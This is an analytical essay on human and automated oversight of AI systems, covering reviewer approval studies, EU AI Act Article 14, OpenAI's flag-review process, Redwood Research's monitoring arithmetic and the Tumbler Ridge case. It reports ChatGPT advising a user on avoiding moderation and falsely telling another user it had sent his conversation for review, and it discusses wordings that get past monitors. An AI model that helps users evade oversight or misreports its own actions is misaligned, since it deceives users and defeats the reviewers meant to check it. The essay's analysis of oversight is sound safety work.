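Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People took at least twice as long with each of the fuller screens as with the short description, and refused a few more legitimate requests. The consequence statement seemed not to help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved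 7 of 30 such requests with each of the fuller screens.

The quality of a consequence statement depends on the monitor that produces it. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could block actions by itself, it cut the share of attacks that one agent completed from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The tasks differed from the volunteers', so the results are not directly comparable, but like Anthropic's study, they raise doubt about how much a person adds once a good automated check is in place.

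Hossain and colleagues show the action on a screen beside the user's own restrictions. To guard against misuse, the screen would have to show the company's rules instead, for example that client lists never leave the firm, because an employee who wants to sell the client list will not write a restriction against it. The reviewing colleague would then judge the action against the company's rule.

People who review an agent's work on a long task face a related problem, because the evidence is scattered through the trace, the record of the agent's steps. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm then judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using the ordinary trace for some and the new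 display for others. They were right in 35 of 48 cases (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the new display.

Even that small gain probably overstates the benefit. The averages in the paper imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. People found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that this was because of the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared whenever the agent's trace recorded the requirement as met, whether or not it was. The study had only twelve participants, so it can't settle much, but their higher confidence in wrong answers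 is worrying.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused visible failures, and sometimes left a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had evidence of it but misread it.

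A well-made fraud, such as a false invoice, is like a silent defect in that it doesn't make the system crash. A reviewer who looks for signs of malfunction will probably approve it, so it seems more useful to give reviewers specific things to check, such as whether the recipient's bank details match those on file.

Software can also organize the evidence before a person reviews it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) grouped related evidence from an agent's work and linked it to the original sources. In most settings, this helped eight AI models acting as monitors identify decisions that a user should check and find the supporting evidence. The main experiments tested the models rather than human reviewers, and the small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a reason not to assume that people would benefit in the same way.

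### Second approvers, planted cases and rotation

Organisations can also redesign the reviewer's job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from the action, adding a second review for consequential actions, planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and scheduling breaks and rotating reviewers to reduce fatigue. They base these proposals on research into other kinds of work, and their position paper does not test them on AI agents.

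Requiring an independent second approver has the clearest rationale as a safeguard against misuse. Suppose two colleagues both had to approve an action, made their mistakes independently, and each performed as well as the volunteers who saw Hossain's consequence statements. They would let through about 6 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 24 per cent for a single approver. They would also let through only 74 per cent of legitimate requests, compared with 86 per cent, which would cause delays and arguments at the firm. If each were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the pair would still catch only about 25 per cent of dangerous actions.

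Assuming that two reviewers judge independently is optimistic. If they look at the same screen, they lack the same facts, and each may think the other has checked. If one of them is the dishonest employee, only the other provides a real check.

There is evidence that planted cases can be used to measure reviewers. Anthropic in effect planted one dangerous prompt in each tester's session, which exposed a weakness that nobody could have inferred from a high approval rate. An employer would need to plant a fair number of cases to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. The result covers only the kinds of fraud that the person planting the cases thought of.

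Planted cases would also make people more attentive if the frequency hypothesis is right, since they make bad requests less rare. Anthropic's design could not show this because each session had only one dangerous prompt. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer may reuse the data to judge staff performance.

The evidence for rotating reviewers is more indirect. If fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, fresh reviewers should do better than tired ones. But if rotation only restored people's early performance, they would still miss five out of six dangerous commands.

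### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will soon require some organisations to make human oversight effective. The requirement covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It would not ordinarily apply to a coding agent unless somebody used the agent for one of those purposes.

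Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online text of the provision, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

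- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe, this list covers power and knowledge well and attention only in part. It doesn't address the overseer's intentions.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

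A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule may therefore work well against honest mistakes but less well against an operator who wants a false match accepted.

None of this applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postpones the high-risk obligations, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

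### Two arguments against relying on overseers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green writes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight asked of them, so requiring a human makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. An agency can buy a bad algorithm, cite the official who checks its output as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

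The best reply to Green's objection is that a law can require effective oversight, not just a human presence. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", and it applies alongside the Act's other requirements, so having an overseer does not excuse a system that fails them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. Green's objection still stands if regulators accept a checklist, but if they insist on experiments, a vendor whose overseers catch one dangerous action in seven will have to admit it.

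That question is still open. Most of the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

Mitchell and colleagues object to current practice for a different reason. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. They argue that people who delegate work to agents stop doing the tasks that taught them to judge that work, and rely instead on surface signs such as fluent writing. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, they may produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without careful review.

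Sceptics can answer that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair point about how hard the job is, but it is weaker as evidence of lasting damage. Much of what they cite comes from self-reports, earlier kinds of automation, and tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot, none of which directly shows that an experienced approver catches fewer bad actions after a year with agents. Planting bad actions among the requests at intervals over that year could show whether this happens.

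The argument also applies less strongly to an independent approver than to a user. The colleague who checks outgoing client lists can judge them without ever using the agent, because they know who the clients are and what a normal request looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI to preserve this kind of knowledge, and an approver who still does the ordinary work gets that practice anyway. A firm that also automates the ordinary work would have to arrange practice separately.

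## How AI companies review flagged conversations

Unlike the dishonest employee, whose colleague checks outgoing files, someone who misuses AI from a personal account usually has nobody checking their work. The only independent person likely to see the misuse is a reviewer at the AI company. A reviewer has no stake in the user's plan and, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, knows to look for misuse. But reviewers mostly read a conversation after the model has answered, and can read only a tiny share of what people write.

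### From a flag to a decision

Suppose that over two weeks a man who has lost his job asks ChatGPT when his old office is busiest, how its type of door lock works, and how long police take to reach a business park. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company would deal with such a user.

Automated systems screen conversations first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file with digital fingerprints of known material. Hash matching can't detect the man because he has uploaded nothing. A classifier that checks one message at a time may also miss him, since each question is innocent by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

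The reasoning models may do better with a case like this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained to label content under a policy and explain its judgement. OpenAI can update the policy faster than it can retrain a classifier, which helps when people who misuse AI change their methods.

If one of these systems flags the man, a trained reviewer reads the conversation, including the surrounding messages, and considers any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. The reviewer might learn from the rest of the conversation that the man is writing a crime novel, or that he has been describing his old manager with growing hatred.

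The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off their access immediately. It may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones, though the user can appeal. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI refers a few of them to the police.

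OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that the team reviewing threats to other people could itself take action, including banning accounts. These reviewers therefore have the authority they need, at least formally, and the weaker factors in the formula are likely to be reach, recognition and the time that effective action takes.

Which conversations get reviewed depends partly on what the company has decided to look for. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report carried in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators in 2025 were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Those conversations were not misuse,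 but a new kind of misuse could escape notice in the same way.

Published material from Anthropic and Google allows only a loose comparison. Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign resembles the last stage of OpenAI's process and reveals little about how Anthropic handles an ordinary flag. Google offers other companies a tool that classifies images and videos and gives each a priority for review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers. People still have to do the review.

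### Why rare harm overwhelms reviewers

The main difficulty is that nearly all users are innocent. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest.

- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Innocent conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
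- Precision: 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Reading the 10,090 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 841 hours, or a full working day for 105 reviewers. Each reviewer would read 96 conversations and, on average, see slightly less than one real case. Five minutes may be too little for a reviewer who has to study several weeks of a user's behaviour. At fifteen minutes each, the company would need 315 reviewers to finish in a day.

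The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Flags per day | Real cases among them | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 105 |
| Classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations | 10,099 | 99 | 1.0% | 105 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent ones | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% | 11 |
| Harm is ten times rarer | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% | 104 |

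Improving a classifier so that it catches nearly all harmful conversations hardly changes the reviewers' workload, because most flags are false. Cutting false flags by 90% reduces the workload by almost 90%, but a company that does this by requiring stronger evidence for each flag will usually miss more harmful conversations too.

OpenAI has not said in either account of its process how many reviewers it employs, how many flags they receive or how long a flag waits for review. In 2025 it called the group that reviews threats to others "a small team". The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to deal with. Both descriptions are consistent with the arithmetic, but neither gives a figure that could be used in it.

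A review team that is too small soon falls behind. If the invented company had 20 reviewers instead of 105, they could read 1,920 flags a day, and another 8,170 would join the backlog. After a week, a new flag would wait about 30 days if the team worked through the queue in order. Reading the most suspicious flags first, as Google's priority scores allow, would help with the obvious cases, but the man with the questions about his old office might stay near the bottom of the queue.

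The real volume is probably higher than in the example. In *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), an investigation for 404 Media, Joseph Cox reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. He also found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations. These contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies to improve them, so they should not be counted as reviewers of flagged misuse.

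In a letter on the website of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI stated that it sent 947 reports, about five a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2024. The reports covered 3,252 pieces of content. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the total is not a count of offenders. Çıtak (2025) notes in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* that the company had also disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. Neither figure shows how many flags reviewers had to read to produce these results, or how much harm they missed.

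### What better sorting can do

OpenAI's November 2026 image classifier produced 48 per cent fewer flags while catching about the same number of abusive images. That nearly doubles precision, whatever it was before, because the same number of real cases is found among about half as many flags. In the invented example, daily flags would fall from 10,090 to about 5,250, and 55 reviewers could do the work of 105, but precision would still be only 1.7 per cent.

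Precision can be far higher when reviewers start with the flags the classifier is surest about. At one of OpenAI's partners, 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags proved correct when checked. A small team can work with that rate, but it leaves out the abusive images that the classifier flagged with less confidence or did not flag at all.

We should not expect the same from conversations. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whatever the user meant by it, but a question about a door lock might come from a burglar, a locksmith or someone who has lost a key. If they type the same words, the classifier cannot tell them apart. Sorting text better probably depends more on seeing the user's other conversations, but reading those takes longer and intrudes further on the user's privacy.

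### How accurate reviewers are

OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies, but its accounts don't include an error rate or how often two reviewers would reach the same decision. At a precision of 0.9 per cent, real cases are about as rare as the rarest targets in Jeremy Wolfe's visual search experiment, where people missed 30 per cent of them. If reviewers missed real cases at the same rate, they would find 63 of the 90 that reached them. This is only a rough warning, because reading a conversation is quite different from searching a picture, and reviewers have more time.

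Reviewers can also ban innocent users by mistake. Even if they correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 10,000 innocent conversations, they would ban 100 innocent users a day, which is more than the number of harmful users they could ban.

Companies can easily measure agreement between reviewers in a misleading way. Suppose that two reviewers separately read the same 1,000 flagged conversations. Each finds 10 violations, but only 5 of them are the same. The reviewers agree on 990 conversations, or 99 per cent, because they both dismiss nearly everything. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 conversations that at least one of them considered a violation. To show whether its reviewers apply the rules consistently, a company would have to publish the second figure.

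Appeals reveal some wrongful bans but not missed harm, because a fraudster won't complain when a reviewer dismisses a flag on their conversation. To find misses, the company would have to plant known cases in the queue or have a second team reread a sample of dismissed flags. It would also need to examine some conversations that the classifier never flagged. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain no harmful ones, so this check is expensive because reviewers must read many more.

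OpenAI says that its systems and trained reviewers also look for signs of acute distress in teenagers and may notify their parents. This safeguard is not aimed at misuse, but it shows that having reviewers does not prove a review process works. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports that the alerts did not reach parents. Such a failure can begin with the classifier, the reviewer or the message itself, and an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell which.

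### Long projects and single answers

Even an inaccurate and rather slow review process can be useful against someone who needs to use the AI repeatedly, according to *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The essay is about how developers could prevent catastrophes even if they can't make refusals reliable.

Redwood assumes that a small group without top expertise would need a great deal of advice to build a biological weapon, probably hundreds of questions and possibly thousands. The company therefore has many chances to catch them, and needs only one. In Redwood's example, the group needs 100 answers. People can check only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of all questions, and the automated monitor has just a 5 per cent chance of sending any particular harmful question to them. The chance of catching the group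 before it finishes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4 per cent

The same formula gives much worse results for shorter projects.

| Harmful questions needed | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Someone who needs only one answer will almost certainly get it without being flagged. If the conversation is flagged, the reviewer can close the account, but only after the user has read the answer. Redwood accepts that its plan would be weaker if 1 to 30 very good answers were enough to make a biological attack much easier. It doubts that so few would be enough, but calls this a possible crux.

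Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, which may have prevented further questions, but the users could keep the guides. It is still unclear how much such answers add to what people can find elsewhere.

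Redwood's figure of 99.4 per cent also assumes that each question is a fresh, independent chance to catch the user. But someone who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can reuse it. Suppose that a fifth of attackers have such a wording and are never flagged, while the monitor has a 6.25 per cent chance of catching each question from the others. The average chance of catching a question is still 5 per cent, but the company catches only about 80 per cent of attackers. Redwood's answer is to use several different monitors, some of which are given only part of the conversation, so that a single trick is unlikely to get past them all.

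The calculation also leaves out mistakes by the human reviewer. If reviewers had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each harmful question they saw, the chance of catching a group that needs 100 answers would fall only to 92 per cent. But their mistakes may not be independent, because a reviewer who has dismissed a user as a harmless student may well dismiss the next flag for the same reason.

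Delay does more harm. If a user can ask another 50 questions while a flag waits in the queue, only flags on the first 50 help, and the chance is again about 92 per cent. If the user can finish the whole project in that time, the chance is zero. This is a serious problem with agents, which can do in an hour what would take a person several days. In the espionage campaign, Claude could break in within hours. Redwood suggests pausing users who have many questions waiting for review, which would protect against delay but lock out some innocent people.

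The risk also grows with the number of people who try. If 200 independent groups each had a 0.6 per cent chance of escape, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one got through. Redwood proposes that the company commit in advance to shutting its biology service, or making it considerably more reliable, if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

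Redwood would remove dangerous biology from the main model and offer it separately, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had proved their identity with something like a passport. Experts would read the most suspicious questions, and the company would permanently ban anyone they caught and report them to the FBI. Without the identity checks, a banned user could open another account with a clean record. Before relying on this system, the company would hire teams of biologists and language model specialists to try to get about 50 harmful questions past it.

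Redwood treats cybercrime differently because thousands of people already hack for a living, and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. It estimates that an AI company aiming to keep the damage below $100 million might tolerate up to 100,000 criminal questions. Review would then succeed by limiting the total damage, even though many individual crimes would still go ahead.

Many frauds fall somewhere in between. A romance scammer has to make contact, win the victim's affection and then ask for money, stages that OpenAI calls "the ping", "the zing" and "the sting". OpenAI disrupted a new operation in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT to write messages. A reviewer who spots the pattern during the zing may save the victim's money. But the man with forty false invoices can have his agent send them all in one session, and a bookkeeper may have paid before a reviewer reads the conversation.

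### What the work costs reviewers and users

Reviewers spend their days with material that most people would find distressing. The best-known accounts come from workers in Kenya who labelled text to train ChatGPT's filters, which is a different job from reviewing flagged users but involves similar material. They read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day for $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to a Time investigation described in Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one worker recalled having nightmares and becoming afraid of people.

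This happens at more than one company and with more than text. According to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*, twelve current and former workers at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told Business Insider that they regularly came across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse. These reports show that the work can seriously harm reviewers, but not what share of them it harms.

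Better classifiers may make each reviewer's day worse, because more of the flags they read are real abuse. Someone who reads 96 flags sees about one real case when precision is 0.9 per cent, and 69 when it is 72 per cent. The team as a whole sees no more abuse than before and needs fewer hours, but if a company cut staff to match, the few remaining reviewers would see all of it. It would do better to use some of the saved hours to shorten shifts.

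Human review reduces users' privacy. In the invented example, reviewers read about 111 innocent conversations for every harmful one, which adds up to about 3.65 million innocent conversations a year. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, keeps the work inside secure systems and requires confidentiality. However, Çıtak points out that users cannot opt out of safety monitoring, though they can opt out of having their conversations train future models.

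Many people probably don't know that anyone might read what they type. Someone who works with the prompts in the separate project to improve ChatGPT told Cox that users would not imagine it. Contractors on that project do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it admits that some get through. Removing details is even harder in a misuse review, where a name or address may be what shows that a threat is real. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 2025 court ruling in Europe made the company that collects the data responsible for telling users.

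Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether their conversation has been sent for human review. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a user that it had sent his conversation for review. A former OpenAI safety researcher discovered this by reading the whole exchange, which concerned delusions rather than misuse.

People can also seek stored conversations for purposes other than review. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times sought 20 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI, which fought the request, said the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion. A service that deleted every conversation immediately would have had none to hand over, but its reviewers couldn't have read them to check for misuse.

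Redwood thinks people should stop expecting privacy when they use powerful models, much as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor. That seems reasonable for a specialist biology service whose customers have shown their passports, but it is much harder to accept for a chatbot that people consult about their marriages and health.

### Where reviewers cannot look

People who don't want their conversations read, including those who misuse AI, can go elsewhere. Company reviewers can't see what people do with downloaded models, and Redwood says its approach does not help with those models at all. Redwood instead suggests not releasing dangerously capable models for download until the world has better defences, which company reviewers have no power to arrange.

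A service that keeps no records is a less extreme case. It can still run a classifier while the user is typing and block an answer immediately. OpenAI already uses classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. But if the service then deletes the conversation, as privacy-minded customers want, a reviewer cannot check whether last week's question about door locks is part of the same project as today's question about police response times.

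Some gaps remain even in services that keep records. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT without logging in, so a reviewer has no account to ban or history to examine. A careful person can also split a harmful project between several companies, so that each company's reviewers see only a few unremarkable questions. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) may give it knowledge that the company's monitors lack. Redwood suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only to large corporate customers, whom a company can at least identify and hold to a contract.

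## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

A reviewer who finds a worrying conversation can close the account, but this only stops the person from using the chatbot. If the person may be planning to hurt someone, the reviewer also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI made this decision about one user in June 2025 and now faces more than thirty lawsuits over the result.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

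OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed the outline of what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

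On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave that account to the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

The Wall Street Journal reported that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) covers both reports and a court order stating that she created the second account after OpenAI removed the first.

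The husband of a woman killed at the school is suing OpenAI. He alleges that its investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. He also alleges that concern for the company's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety staff. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its valuation. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

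The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT did. The husband alleges that it advised her to present violent requests as fiction, and that its last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

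### What worked and what failed

The automated system detected the first account among those of hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers took it seriously enough to ban it. If the Journal's report is right, several employees were worried enough to discuss calling the police. So inattention, which led Anthropic's testers to approve dangerous commands, was not the main problem in June 2025.

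Requiring an imminent threat before referring a user to the police was a problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a careful reviewer in June could have correctly judged that it was not imminent. US prosecutors, who have charged a man with conspiring with the attacker, say the two began discussing the preparations in November. Imminence may be a sensible test for sending officers to someone's home immediately, but it excludes the cases in which the police would have the most time to act.

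The ban also failed, because she kept using ChatGPT through another account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her. OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals as evidence that its model behaved well, but a long run of refusals is also a warning sign. If many of them came on the second account, the company had repeated chances to notice her again.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would not have taken away her access to guns. A ban can prevent an attack only if the attacker needs the chatbot to carry it out, and the two sides dispute whether she did. In the invoice fraud, by contrast, the AI agent carries out much of the crime, so closing the account at least interrupts it.

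Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns came back about a month before the attack, so a report from OpenAI might have changed the decision to return them. But the RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon, while a court filing in November alleged that the attacker had used a returned gun. Even after a referral, the police might have visited her, found no grounds to act and left.

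The June decision is also hard to judge from one case, because we would need to know how many other accounts looked the same to the reviewers. A referral was clearly worth making if ten other users had written similar things, but much less obviously so if 100,000 had and none of them hurt anybody. More of her conversations should become public, since a judge ruled on 3 December that OpenAI could not keep them all sealed. They will help outsiders see what the reviewers saw, but not how many other accounts looked similar.

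### A choice between two errors

A company that reports users may report someone who would never have hurt anybody, or fail to report someone who goes on to attack. Making one of these mistakes less often usually means making the other more often, so the company has to decide how bad each one is.

Let p be the chance that the user will attack, C_w the cost of a wrongful referral and C_m the cost of a missed attack. Suppose for now that a referral always prevents the attack. If the company stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_m. If it refers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w, because the referral is a mistake only when the user is harmless. Referring is the better choice when

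p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_w

which rearranges to

**p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)**

If a missed attack counts 99 times as much as a wrongful referral, the company should call the police once the probability of an attack reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. At that threshold, it would report a user who is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. Many people would give a missed school shooting even more weight, which would lower the threshold further.

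A referral does not always prevent the attack. If it does so with probability q, the company should count only the harm it can expect to avoid, q × C_m, and the threshold becomes C_w / (C_w + q × C_m). The table shows how much q affects the threshold.

| Cost of a missed attack compared with a wrongful referral | Threshold if a referral always works | Threshold if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
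| 9 times | 10% | 53% |
| 99 times | 1% | 9.2% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A company's threshold for referring a user to the police should depend partly on how the police can respond. It makes sense to refer on weaker evidence if officers have training, legal powers and somewhere to send a troubled person than if they will only file the report.

The formula also suggests using different thresholds for different responses. If messaging a parent worked as well as a police visit and did a tenth of the harm when mistaken, the threshold would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But a message may not work as well, and some parents would make matters worse.

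### Why reviewers can seldom estimate the chance

Reviewers need a value for p to use the formula, and they rarely have a good one. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people flagged for violent talk would go on to attack someone. A reviewer notices a sign, such as questions about a particular building, that is 20 times as common among future attackers as among everyone else. This is strong evidence, but it raises the chance of an attack only to about 0.2 per cent, well below the 1 per cent threshold. If the starting figure were 1 in 1,000, the same sign would raise the chance to about 2 per cent, which is above the threshold, and the reviewer should call the police.

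The right decision therefore depends on whether the starting figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer can't tell which by reading the conversation more carefully. Intuition doesn't help much either, because both figures feel "very unlikely".

A company would struggle to measure the starting figure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have to follow 100,000 flagged users, perhaps for years, to expect even ten attacks. It would also have to identify those users and check whether they had committed a crime, which would be a serious intrusion. The figure would also keep changing, because the company changes its classifiers and therefore the kind of person it flags.

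Practice does not solve the problem either, because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get better at judging a 10 per cent chance of rain because they learn the next day whether it rained. A reviewer who dismisses a flag will probably never hear of the user again. The user may have been harmless, or may have attacked somebody under a name that the company never connected to the account. If the reviewer refers a user to the police and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or the user may have been harmless, such as someone writing a novel.

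Reviewers tend to need signs that are easier to see than a probability, and the obvious ones are a named target, a weapon and a date. Someone who mentions all three is probably much more dangerous than someone who mentions none. But a rule that requires all three will miss people who are still deciding what to do, or who keep the details to themselves.

### What OpenAI changed

In 2025 OpenAI's stated test for a referral was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. By April 2026 OpenAI was still looking for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer expected users to have discussed a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. In the formula's terms, OpenAI had lowered its threshold, though it gave no number.

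O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. That is plausible, but it doesn't test the new criteria, because everyone now knows what that user did. A better test would be to give reviewers old conversations from many users, including that user's or a similar one, without telling them the outcomes, and see which they refer.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", so the company may have already loosened its criteria before the attack. If it had, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and OpenAI says this account would have met them. Companies that loosen their criteria should probably review serious cases they decided under the old ones.

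OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence. The contacts could make a real difference, because a referral is of little use if it takes a week to reach the right police station.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no list of countries and no count of arrests or charges. The total can't confirm OpenAI's claim that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. If each of 200 referred users had a 1 per cent chance of attacking, about two would be expected to attack, and the other 198 referrals would be false alarms.

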